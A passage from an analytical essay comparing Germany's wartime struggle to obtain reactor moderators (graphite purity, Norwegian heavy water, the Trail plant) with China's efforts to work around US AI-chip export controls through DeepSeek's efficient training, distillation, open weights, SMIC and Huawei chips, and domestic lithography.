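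Manufacturers make graphite by heating coke, a carbon-rich solid left over from processing oil or coal, to about 2,400°C. Heating it to 3,000°C drives off many of the metals but leaves most of the boron, so a maker of reactor graphite has to start with coke that contains very little. Park and colleagues corrected the wartime measurements of five graphites:

| Material | Ash left after burning | Capture per atom (millibarns) | Share due to impurities (millibarns) |
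|---|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | None | 3.2 | 0 |
| AGOT, made for the Chicago reactor | 0.030% | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| Speer | 0.045% | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| US Graphite's DCC | 0.053% | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| National Carbon's AGX | 0.075% | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Siemens | 0.092% | 7.7 | 4.5 |

The Americans nearly missed their chance to use graphite. In early 1941 the largest producer, National Carbon, told the physicist Leo Szilard that boron-free graphite would take more research than it wanted to do. But a small Pennsylvania firm, Speer, had noticed that petroleum coke from the nearby Kendall refinery was unusually pure. Two physicists from the bomb project visited Speer the following winter and persuaded it to leave out dirtier materials, although this halved its yield of graphite from the coke. In May 1942 Fermi tested the graphite and got 0.995 neutrons in each generation for every neutron in the previous one,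 just short of the 1 that a chain reaction needs.

The government then gave graphite its highest wartime priority and took over National Carbon's production within a week. The company raised its furnaces to 3,000°C and doubled the heating time. Its workers even washed their clothes with boron-free soap. Most of the improvement came from the better raw material. Switching from ordinary coke to the Pennsylvania coke had cut capture by 1.0 millibarn, and the extra purification cut it by a further 0.4.

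Siemens had also used American petroleum coke, until imports stopped in January 1940, three months before Germany invaded Norway. It later had to use various cokes made from coal, which were less pure. No surviving record shows which coke went into the blocks that Bothe tested a year after the imports ended, so the lost supply may not explain the boron in them. But the loss left Germany with no obvious source of purer coke for making graphite, the substitute for Norwegian heavy water, and German steelmakers were already short of every kind of coke.

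Purer carbon existed in small amounts. In March 1940 Georg Joos, at Göttingen, made carbon from sugar with less than one boron atom per million. He suggested ordering a few kilograms, but a reactor needed hundreds of tons. The sugar carbon was also a light foam. Hanle repeated the tests after moving to Giessen and found that boron levels varied between batches of sugar.

Sources disagree about why the army did not pursue purification. Waltham writes that the physicists had worked out further refining steps but that the army ruled out trials because of the cost. In its report, the army instead called it "practically impossible to produce carbon with a higher degree of purity". Both could be true if the army meant that nobody could do it at an acceptable price, but the report is better evidence because it dates from the decision. Waltham also writes that the physicists recognised that impurities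 were probably to blame, but this was Hanle's view, not Bothe's.

After the war, a former Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time, but nobody had asked. Park and colleagues suspect he was thinking of hotter furnaces, which would have removed metals but left the boron. A method for removing boron with chlorine gas came only in 1947. Park and colleagues conclude that a graphite reactor was infeasible for Germany in 1942. Their conclusion is convincing for the graphite Siemens was selling but less certain for what a determined search might have found, since American manufacturers had also been discouraging until someone found the right coke.

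### Enriched uranium

Germany could also have changed the fuel by enriching the uranium. Heisenberg's preferred design, enriched uranium in ordinary water, needed no scarce moderator. In December 1939 he wrote that only enrichment could make a reactor smaller than a cubic metre. Enrichment would have made graphite usable too, since Bothe had rejected carbon only for unenriched uranium. According to the army's report, both carbon and ordinary water might become suitable if large-scale enrichment succeeded.

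Germany lacked a raw material it needed to use graphite in place of heavy water. It could not afford the other substitute, enrichment, because that needed an industry of its own. Waltham considers an effort on the American scale impossible for Germany, whose fission project never had more than 70 scientists. The United States, which did build enrichment plants, spent $2 billion on its whole bomb project.

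### How DeepSeek trained a model on restricted chips

Chinese developers have had to use fewer accelerators rather than replace them. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training it on 2,048 H800s, chips in which Nvidia had slowed the links between processors to comply with the first export rules. The processors themselves ran at full speed, but they exchanged data slowly and DeepSeek did not have many of them.

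DeepSeek-V3's biggest saving came from an architecture called mixture of experts. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary "dense" model uses every weight to process every token. DeepSeek-V3 instead divides most of its weights among many small networks, called experts. For each token, a routing step picks eight experts to use along with one that is always active. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token.

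DeepSeek also reduced the memory needed to run the model. A language model keeps a record of the text it has already processed so that it does not have to recompute it for each new token, and V3 stores that record in compressed form. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, compare it with two dense models, one from Alibaba and one from Meta:

| Model | Weights (billions) | Training operations per token (billions) | Stored record per token (kilobytes) |
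|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 250 | 70 |
| Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 | 72 | 394 | 328 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 | 405 | 2,448 | 516 |

DeepSeek's main training run took just under two months. If it had needed as much computation per token as Llama's, it would have taken about 17 months on the same chips, assuming they worked equally efficiently.

Mixture of experts makes the H800's slow links a bigger problem, because the experts sit on different chips and each token has to travel to the ones that process it. At first, moving data took about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets a chip compute on one batch of text while it sends and receives data for another. They also limited each token to four servers and set aside 20 of each chip's processing units to handle the traffic. The slow links still reduced the amount of arithmetic the chips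 could do, but by far less than if the chips had sat idle during transfers.

The engineers also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory each number takes and can in theory double the speed. But the 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so one extreme value can ruin the accuracy of all the numbers scaled with it. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups to limit how many an extreme value could affect, and regularly moved running totals into a more precise format. In trials on smaller models, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce stayed within 0.25 per cent of its value in 16-bit training.

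The whole training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments. Buying 2,048 chips at about $30,000 each, instead of renting them, would have cost around $60 million. V3 was still a considerable achievement, because in DeepSeek's tests it matched leading American models of 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

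### What efficiency could not supply

DeepSeek's methods made up for much of the H800's slow communication in training, but for less of it when the model answered users. Zhao and colleagues calculate that exchanging data between experts takes at least 242 microseconds in each of V3's 61 layers, or nearly 15 milliseconds per token. That limits a single answer to about 67 tokens a second. Nvidia's GB200 system, which connects 72 newer chips at much higher speed, could in theory reach 1,200. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens of working before it answers, which would take two and a half minutes at 67 tokens a second and about eight seconds at 1,200. The GB200 uses the B200 chip, which BIS still refuses to license for China in nearly all cases.

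Efficient software also does not increase the number of chips a company has. Zhao and colleagues mention rival companies with tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, enough to train larger models or run many experiments at once. DeepSeek's own training has grown too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that uses 49 billion weights per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, compared with 37 billion weights and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3. Multiplying weights per token by the number of tokens suggests that training V4 took about three times as much computation.

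V4 saves the most computation and memory on long texts. Models ordinarily relate each token to all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. V4 compresses the earlier text and examines only parts of it closely. At a million tokens, it needs 27 per cent of the computation per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needed, and 10 per cent of the memory to store its record of earlier tokens. DeepSeek nonetheless places V4 three to six months behind the leading models on reasoning tests.

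V4's engineers also calculated that, for their model, each gigabyte a second of link speed supports about 6.1 trillion operations a second, and that a faster link adds little. This suggests that the 2022 export rule relied too heavily on link speed, since a developer can redesign its software around slow links. BIS had dropped the link-speed test before DeepSeek published V3.

Software can also make a different chip usable. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's accelerators. According to Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026), in China's state-run *Global Times*, DeepSeek says the chips have been proven in its own service.

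Training on Huawei chips would be a harder test. DeepSeek plans to use them for its next model, V5, according to unnamed industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) suggests that this could happen in 2027. Huawei may also be adapting its chips to DeepSeek. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* cites two people who say that DeepSeek is helping to design future Huawei accelerators.

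### Distillation

A developer short of chips can also benefit from training that somebody else has paid for. In distillation, the developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. If the answers show the teacher's working, the student can learn methods of reasoning that the teacher acquired through long and expensive trial and error.

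Developers often distil their own models. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to improve V3. For V4 it first trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then combined their skills in a single model. The combined model wrote its own answers, and the specialists supplied the probability that they would have produced each token. These probabilities are much more informative than a finished answer, but customers of a closed American model usually see only the text.

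American labs can restrict distillation because they keep their best models on their own computers and sell access to them. They can forbid customers to train competing models, close accounts that seem to be collecting training data, and hide the model's reasoning steps. None of these measures is fully effective, because a question asked for distillation can look like any other, and a developer can spread its questions over many accounts. By November 2026 the restrictions had become a significant concern for Chinese developers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a "distillation crackdown" alongside the export controls among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

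Distillation is closer to leakage than to substitution, because the student model benefits from computation done on chips its developer may not be allowed to buy. Distillation cannot fully replace those chips, since the student still needs substantial training of its own and copying a teacher's answers is a poor way to surpass the teacher.

### Weights that anyone can copy

Some developers remove the need for distillation by publishing their models' weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it, and train it further for a particular purpose. DeepSeek has published the weights of V3 and V4, and Alibaba released more than 100 such models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024.

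Heavy water could not be copied the way a trained model can. When France removed 185 kilograms from Vemork, Germany could not use that stock, and replacing it meant repeating the whole enrichment. Copying a file of model weights costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. One company's months of training can therefore serve thousands of others, and no government can recall the file once people have downloaded it.

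The copy still needs chips to run on. V4's larger version has 1.6 trillion weights, which at half a byte each take up 800 gigabytes, as much memory as ten H800s have. Serving one person can take much less hardware. Zhao and colleagues describe a $10,000 server with a single consumer graphics card that runs the full V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second. Serving millions of users still takes many accelerators.

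The controls may have encouraged Chinese developers to share models in this way. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often developers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on them. Around major US policy announcements, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards compression, more efficient fine-tuning and other ways of saving compute.

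The timing is consistent with a response to the controls but does not prove one. ChatGPT appeared within two months of the October 2022 rule and gave developers everywhere a new reason to work on language models. Comparison with the United States removes some of that effect, but not all of it if Chinese developers had more catching up to do. Beijing had also been promoting open-source software before the controls began.

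### A purity limit and savings by degrees

Graphite had to reach a threshold of purity before a reactor would work. Below it, the chain reaction dies out however much graphite the builders add, and a reactor that falls just short produces almost no plutonium. Purer graphite therefore helped German physicists only if they could eventually reach the threshold. Efficiency gains in AI have no such threshold, so a method that saves a tenth of the computation lets a developer train a slightly better model straight away, and the savings from several methods multiply.

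The two cases also differ in who can use the discovery. American physicists had largely stopped publishing on fission by the time they found the Pennsylvania coke, so Germany did not learn of it. Even if Germany had, it would still have needed the coke. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, and an American lab can apply most of them to its own, larger stock of chips. If one side has four times as many chips and a new method doubles what every chip can do, that side still has four times the effective compute.

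Efficiency can therefore narrow the gap only if a method stays secret, helps the weaker chips more, or brings less benefit to developers that already have plenty of compute. DualPipe probably helped the weaker chips more, because an H800 loses more time to data transfer than an H100 does. But even savings that both sides share reduce the number of chips needed to reach any given level of ability, so they steadily weaken a control meant to keep China below a fixed level. They may not defeat a control meant to keep China behind the United States.

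## Making the input at home: German heavy water and Chinese chips

Without usable graphite or enriched uranium, a German reactor needed heavy water, and German chemists knew several ways to make it. Karl-Friedrich Bonhoeffer of Leipzig had helped Norsk Hydro plan the Vemork plant. Paul Harteck of Hamburg had worked on deuterium with Ernest Rutherford in Cambridge. According to Waltham, Bonhoeffer favoured electrolysis in their early discussions, while Harteck thought catalytic exchange would cost less. They approached I. G. Farben, hoping it would take on the work. Germany had not yet built a plant of its own when its invasion of Norway in April 1940 gave it the one at Vemork.

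### The exchange and sulphide processes

Harteck and Hans Suess designed an exchange process that they hoped would produce enough heavy water for one reactor every year. It used two temperatures because, in catalytic exchange, deuterium passes from hydrogen gas to water more readily in the cold. Water runs down a cold tower and takes deuterium from the gas rising past it. The water then enters a hot tower, where it gives much of the deuterium back to the gas, which carries it back up to the cold tower. Deuterium builds up between the towers, where the operator draws off enriched water.

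In 1943 Karl-Hermann Geib, at the Leuna chemical works, developed a version of the exchange process that used hydrogen sulphide instead of hydrogen. Hydrogen sulphide is poisonous and corrosive, but it exchanges deuterium with water without a catalyst. It also circulates in a closed loop, so the plant does not have to keep making fresh hydrogen by electrolysis. That would have suited Germany, which lacked Norway's cheap electricity. Waltham considers it the most cost-effective way known to make heavy water. J. S. Spevack developed the same process at Columbia University at about the same time. Germany never used it, but the large North American plants adopted it after the war.

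### Why the army stayed with Norway

At the end of 1941 Harteck and Clusius, a physical chemist in Munich, proposed a heavy-water plant in Germany. They considered electrolysis, exchange and the repeated distillation of liquid hydrogen. The army's weapons office preferred the Norwegian supply, which was cheaper partly because Norsk Hydro was never paid for the heavy water it made under the occupation.

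A German plant would have been expensive, and within months the army had decided that fission was irrelevant to the war. Relying on free heavy water was sensible for a project of such low priority, but it left the whole supply within the Allies' reach.

After the ferry sank in February 1944, attempts to build a heavy-water plant in Germany dragged on for another year amid bitter disputes with I. G. Farben over prices and patents. Meanwhile, the existing stock was becoming less pure because heavy water absorbs ordinary moisture from the air. German scientists tried to build a small repurification plant with equipment taken from Norway. Air raids on Hamburg and Berlin then forced the laboratories to move to the countryside.

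### What a second source took at Trail

The plant at Trail, British Columbia, gives some idea of how long Germany would have needed. Britain had asked the United States for heavy water in 1941, when the American product cost $1,130 a pound. Harold Urey and the chemist Hugh Taylor suggested the Trail fertiliser works, which already had 3,215 electrolysis cells and 75 megawatts of hydroelectric power. In July 1942 the American government agreed to pay for the conversion, which cost $2.8 million.

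The company built a tower in which exchange over a catalyst raised the deuterium content from 0.015 to 2.3 per cent. Additional electrolysis cells then brought it to 99.8 per cent. At full output Trail made 1,000 pounds a month, or 5.4 tonnes a year. Using 75 megawatts for electrolysis with no recovery of deuterium would have yielded little more than one tonne a year, by the calculation used earlier for Vemork. Running the plant cost about $700,000 a year, or $58 a pound at full output, which was a twentieth of the 1941 price.

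Sources disagree about when Trail began to deliver. Andrews, Andrews and Mason (2021), in *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research*, date the first deliveries to 16 June 1943, at only 35 pounds a month, and full output to December 1944. Waltham dates the start of production to January 1944. Perhaps Waltham does not count the earlier deliveries, which would have totalled only about 100 kilograms by then.

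Trail's output was probably not enough for the first heavy-water reactor, which went critical near Chicago on 15 May 1944, although Waltham writes that it was. Even at full output from January, Trail would have made only about two tonnes by then, and the physicists in Cambridge had estimated that a reactor needed three to six. The United States had also built three heavy-water plants of its own, which probably supplied much of the rest.

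The table applies Trail's pace to the dates on which Germany might have decided to build:

| Decision to build | First deliveries | Full output |
|---|---|---|
| July 1942: Trail itself | June 1943 or January 1944 | December 1944 |
| December 1941: Harteck and Clusius propose a German plant | November 1942 or June 1943 | May 1944 |
| March 1943: after the sabotage | February or September 1944 | August 1945 |
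| March 1944: after the ferry sinks | February or September 1945 | August 1946 |

Germany would have needed to approve a heavy-water plant in 1941 to bring it to full output before the surrender in May 1945. Even that timeline is optimistic, because Trail started with a large electrolysis plant and nobody bombed it. Germany had the chemists and the processes, and $2.8 million was not a large sum for a country at war. But it could not recover the 14 months between the proposal and the sabotage, when it still had Norwegian heavy water and saw no need to pay for its own.

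### SMIC's wafers and yields

China has had much longer to prepare than Germany did, because Washington has tightened its controls in stages and Chinese companies could keep buying many foreign machines while they developed their own. But they have to replace several inputs at once, and their progress is very uneven.

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has sold 7-nanometre chips since 2022. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), imported ASML machines still print every advanced chip that China makes. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports on a teardown of a Huawei processor made with SMIC's N+3 process, which packs circuits more densely than its predecessors but remains well behind foreign processes in efficiency.

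An accelerator is harder to make than a phone chip because its die is much larger and so more likely to have a defect. Tom's Hardware quotes a SemiAnalysis estimate that SMIC's 7-nanometre process leaves about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, around double the figure for two TSMC processes. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without a defect is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. For a phone chip of one square centimetre, that share is 87 per cent at SMIC and 93 per cent at TSMC, and for an accelerator die of six square centimetres it is 43 and 66 per cent. Both companies can save some flawed dies by switching off the faulty parts.

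The American Enterprise Institute puts the yield of SMIC's 5-nanometre process as low as 20 per cent and its cost at 40 to 50 per cent above TSMC's. If the extra cost applies to each wafer, and TSMC's yield is 66 per cent, a working SMIC die costs nearly five times as much as TSMC's. SMIC and Huawei have been willing to pay for expensive production at home, unlike the German army in 1941.

SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers also have far more printing capacity than Huawei's accelerators require. The institute estimates that they bought about 90 immersion DUV machines in 2024 alone, each able to make up to 2.4 million exposures a year. A 7-nanometre wafer needs roughly 100 exposures, including the repeated ones, so those machines could in theory print about two million wafers a year. At 43 per cent yield, a wafer provides about 40 good accelerator dies, so Huawei needs only about 40,000 wafers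 to meet its 2026 target of 1.6 million dies.

The real margin is much smaller than this fiftyfold gap, since no factory runs its machines nonstop and many of the machines make ordinary chips. But it is wide enough to suggest that a shortage of lithography machines is not currently limiting Huawei's output.

### Huawei's accelerators

The American Enterprise Institute puts Huawei's 2025 shipments at 800,000 Ascend accelerators. Most contained stockpiled dies made by TSMC, so the total is a poor guide to what SMIC could produce. The 2026 target is 1.6 million dies, which might mean only 800,000 accelerators again, because Huawei has put two dies in some accelerators. Even so, Chinese production would have grown considerably, because SMIC would have to replace the TSMC dies as the stockpile ran out.

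CSIS's earlier projection that Huawei would make 1.9 million Ascend chips over 2024 and 2025 looks too high. If Huawei shipped 800,000 in 2025, it would have needed to make 1.1 million in 2024 to meet the projection. CSIS may have been counting dies rather than chips, or the forecast may have been wrong.

Huawei's current accelerators belong to the Ascend 950 family. In September 2026 the company brought forward the launch of its next training chip, the 960DT, by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the *Global Times*. An earlier launch does not necessarily mean more chips. Huawei admitted at the event where it announced the new date that it could not meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

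Huawei raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60 per cent and blamed a tight supply of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, equal to a fifth of all the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2025. DeepSeek wants them for running its models, but leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips.

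Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, says the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is plausible, but outselling Nvidia was not very hard, because its legal sales of the H20 had almost stopped by late 2025. Official sales figures also leave out smuggled chips. If Nanos and colleagues are right that restricted Nvidia chips drawing 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, those chips are about as numerous as Huawei's entire 2025 output, and most are more powerful than Huawei's.

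Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its SuperPod design will soon allow clusters of up to 100,000 Ascends. CSIS argues that concentrating compute in this way matters more than China's national total, because China needs only one laboratory with enough compute to compete at the frontier. But larger clusters make the shortage of chips worse. If an Ascend does a third of the work of a rival chip, a cluster needs at least three times as many chips to match a rival cluster, along with their memory and networking.

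### High-bandwidth memory

Memory may be a tighter limit than the main dies. Cut off from the latest foreign memory, Huawei has used its own memory design for the first time in an accelerator, the Ascend 950. It has disclosed very little about production, and no reliable figure for volume is public. The price rise fits a memory shortage, although Huawei did not name the scarce component.

CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, announced on 20 September 2026 that its fifth-generation process had entered mass production. Ma presents this as one of several breakthroughs, but the chips CXMT unveiled were LPDDR5X, a low-power type used mainly in phones and laptops. High-bandwidth memory also requires connecting stacked chips with thousands of tiny vertical wires. The announcement is therefore evidence that CXMT can make better memory chips, but not that Huawei can get enough finished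 stacks.

### Imported and home-made DUV machines

China can make advanced chips for years with the DUV machines it has stockpiled, as long as they keep working, so servicing is the more urgent weakness. The MATCH Act would ban foreign companies from maintaining immersion machines that Chinese chipmakers already own. Chinese factories have been preparing for this by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market, according to Tom's Hardware.

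Chinese-made machines would offer better protection, and the first ones now exist. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin) names the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023. It plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers roughly 130 a year. At the 2027 rate, Aishengna would need four and a half years to build as many machines as Chinese companies bought from ASML in 2024.

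Another problem is that the Chinese machine's closest ASML equivalent dates from 2008. Aishengna has also published nothing about how many wafers the machine prints in an hour or how accurately it aligns one layer with the next. JP Morgan's analysts doubt that a handful of machines proves an ability to manufacture at scale. The factories that receive the first machines will test them before using them for volume production.

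The machines also depend on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that China's leading model uses projection lenses from Zeiss, a German company that says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Many other critical parts come from Japan, and late deliveries have held production to about five machines this year. For now, Aishengna is only partly a second source, because a control on components could stop it.

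Chinese toolmakers have done much better at other steps in chipmaking than at lithography. China's semiconductor industry association says that domestic tools made up 35 per cent of Chinese chip factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. The share was above 40 per cent for etching and for depositing thin films, but 18 per cent for lithography, where most of the domestic machines were for older chips and packaging.

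### The EUV prototype

A Chinese EUV machine would spare SMIC many of its repeated exposures. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a prototype in Shenzhen had been producing EUV light since early 2025. A team that included former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's technology, using parts from older ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The prototype had produced no working chips, mainly because the team could not get mirrors and other optics as good as those Zeiss makes for ASML.

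Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved in China's project to develop its own EUV lithography. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, publicly confirmed the project in October 2026, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). How far the project has progressed is still uncertain.

*China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes a 15-watt prototype light source from the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method, and the sources in ASML's production machines have about 600. With the same optics and wafers, a 15-watt source would take about 40 times as long as ASML's to make each exposure. The source must also run reliably for months without dirtying the mirrors, and a demonstration cannot prove that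 it will.

Forecasts differ widely:

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive | April 2025 | China will need "many, many years" |
| Chinese government | Reported December 2025 | Working chips from the prototype by 2028 |
| People close to the project | December 2025 | Working chips by 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | October 2026 | A commercial light source between 2029 and 2031 |
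| South Korean specialists | October 2026 | Probably no viable machine before about 2036 |

The later dates may be compatible with the earlier ones. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, but commercial chips made with its EUV machines did not appear until 2019. China could make a few chips with its prototype in 2030 and still have no machine fit for a factory in 2036. It should need less time than ASML did, because it has ASML machines to copy.

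The optimistic dates should be treated with some caution. CSIS reported earlier that Huawei was aiming for 5-nanometre production with EUV by 2026 and large volumes in 2027, but by August 2026 the Shenzhen prototype had not exposed any wafers. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes two South Korean professors on why Chinese companies publicise such early work. Ahn Jin-ho thinks the announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that controls are futile, while Kim Hyung-joon cites pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Their explanations fit Langdao Silex better than the Shenzhen project, which its managers kept secret.

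### Whether denial speeds up home production

Beijing wanted China to make its own chips well before the broad controls of October 2022, though critics often argue that the controls push China to do so sooner. It created a national investment fund for chipmaking in 2014, and in 2019 it began offering Chinese chip experts abroad signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The October 2022 rule therefore cannot have started China's effort, but earlier American restrictions may have made it more urgent. Washington started pressing the Netherlands to withhold EUV machines in 2018 and put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019.

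Spending, orders and official policy changed after each round of controls:

| Change in the controls | What followed in China |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019: pressure on the Dutch over EUV; Huawei joins the Entity List | 2019: recruitment drive for chip experts; by 2020 Huawei is approaching ASML staff |
| October 2022: American rule on chips and tools | 2023: a new Communist Party commission takes charge of technology policy; Aishengna is founded |
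| 2023–2024: Japanese and Dutch tool controls | 2024: record spending of $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment |
| December 2024: controls on memory and more toolmakers | 2025: the toolmaker SiCarrier wins over 10 billion yuan of orders; at the end of the year, Beijing requires new factory capacity to use at least 50 per cent domestic equipment |
| January 2026: Washington opens the way to H200 sales | September 2026: Huawei brings forward its next accelerator |

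The sequence only partly supports the critics. In 2024 Chinese chipmakers spent most of their record budget on foreign machines because they expected to lose access to them, so the tool controls initially increased imports. The AI boom also gave Chinese companies a reason to expand regardless of US policy, and state funding might have grown without the controls.

Domestic toolmakers have probably gained the most from denial, because factories that cannot buy proven foreign machines have to try Chinese ones. The 50 per cent requirement also guarantees the toolmakers a market. The factories can report faults, and the toolmakers can use their sales income to fix them. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, took in 27 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6 billion in all of 2020.

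Three people familiar with the EUV project told Reuters that the controls had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. Without the controls, SMIC could have bought EUV machines and made better chips much more cheaply, though it would have depended on ASML. The controls have therefore probably accelerated Chinese toolmaking while holding back Chinese chipmaking. Whether they have sped up "self-sufficiency" depends on whether the term refers to tools or chips.

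Guaranteed sales have not solved all of the Chinese toolmakers' problems. In March 2026 SMIC's co-founder and the heads of three other Chinese chip companies still called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for national consolidation. Beijing is redirecting its third chip fund, worth $47.5 billion, towards lithography and design software. The effort is large, but nobody can predict from its budget when China will have a working EUV machine.

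### Whether the H200 offer changed China's plans

If denying China chips pushes it to make its own, offering it better foreign chips should weaken that push. The January 2026 rule, which made such an offer, partly tests this. A month later, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran 2026) found no sign that the offer was changing China's plans. Beijing was approving imports selectively and had reportedly told companies to buy foreign chips only when they needed them. It also made some approvals conditional on purchases of Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30.

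Huawei's acceleration of its plans in September is further evidence that the offer did not slow the push for domestic chips. The earlier controls could still have helped to start or strengthen that push. Companies that have lost access to foreign chips, regained it and lost it again have good reason to keep a domestic supplier, even after some controls are lifted.

With its purchasing condition, Beijing is doing roughly what the German army declined to do in 1941. It is making companies pay for a domestic source while a better foreign one is available, so that the domestic source will exist if the foreign one disappears. As a result, developers get less compute now than they could otherwise buy.

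A rough calculation suggests that Beijing's condition could keep out more than three-quarters of the H200s that Washington was prepared to let in. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the American rule would allow China to buy nearly a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable accelerators its own factories were expected to make in 2026. Domestic output would therefore be below 500,000. If the 70 refers to Chinese chips, and Beijing applied the ratio to the number of chips in every purchase, companies could import at most about 214,000 H200s.

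## How much the loss of heavy water delayed Germany

German physicists thought a reactor would need four to five tons of heavy water, and the Cambridge team that worked with the French stock estimated three to six. Both estimates were roughly right. The first American heavy-water reactor used about 6.3 tons, and modern simulations of the German design give a minimum of roughly 3.5 tons. Germany never had that much. Historians still disagree about how much the shortage mattered, partly because some are asking about its effect on a German reactor, others about its effect on a German bomb, and others about its effect on the Allies' fear of one.

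### The waiting time for a reactor

Suppose a reactor needs R kilograms of heavy water, the programme already has S, and a plant delivers p every month. The wait in months is

(R − S)/p

According to Hydro, Vemork was producing 100 kilograms a month by the start of 1942. At that rate, a programme with no stock would need 40 months to get four tons and 50 months to get five.

An attack that destroys a quantity L of the stock adds L/p months to the wait, and stopping production for t months adds another t. The delay does not depend on R, so it is the same whether the reactor needs three tons or six. In February 1943 the saboteurs destroyed about 500 kilograms and stopped production for five months, which gives a delay of 500/100 + 5, or ten months. This counts part of the loss twice, because refilling the cells took up some of the five months, so the true delay was between five and ten months.

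The formula gives no value for the period after the American bombing, because p fell to zero. From then on, the wait depended on when Germany could build its own plant, and it never finished one.

Jomar Brun estimated that, because of the whole campaign, Germany received 2.5 tons of heavy water from Vemork instead of perhaps five, as Grimnes reports in his chapter of Njølstad and colleagues. The monthly production figures give a roughly similar loss. Vemork lost five months of production in 1943 and nearly 18 months between the bombing and the German surrender, about 2.3 tons in all, and the saboteurs destroyed another half a ton.

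If Vemork had delivered a steady 100 kilograms a month and Germany had reached five tons by May 1945, its stock would have passed 3.5 tons in about February 1944 and four tons that July. These dates are rough, because the plant expansion the Germans wanted would have made them earlier, while losses from spills and contamination would have made them later.

### The Leipzig experiment of 1942

In the spring of 1942 Heisenberg and the experimental physicist Robert Döpel built a sphere of uranium and heavy water in Leipzig. They put a neutron source at its centre and counted more neutrons coming out than the source emitted. In earlier German experiments, which mostly used paraffin as the moderator, the materials had absorbed more neutrons than fission released.

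The neutron gain is usually given as 13 per cent, though *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) gives it as 1 per cent. Either figure supports Heisenberg and Döpel's conclusion that they could get a working reactor simply by making the arrangement bigger. A larger sphere has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. In June 1942 the uranium reacted with water, and the fire destroyed the apparatus.

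Döpel's experiment used about 140 kilograms of heavy water, less than the 185 kilograms that France had taken from Norway on loan two years earlier. Halban and Kowarski used that stock to reach a similar result in Cambridge by December 1940. If Germany had captured it, Heisenberg might have had the German result a year or more sooner, while the army was still in charge of the project. The stock was tiny compared with what a reactor needed, but it was enough for the experiment that showed a reactor could work.

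### The last reactor at Haigerloch

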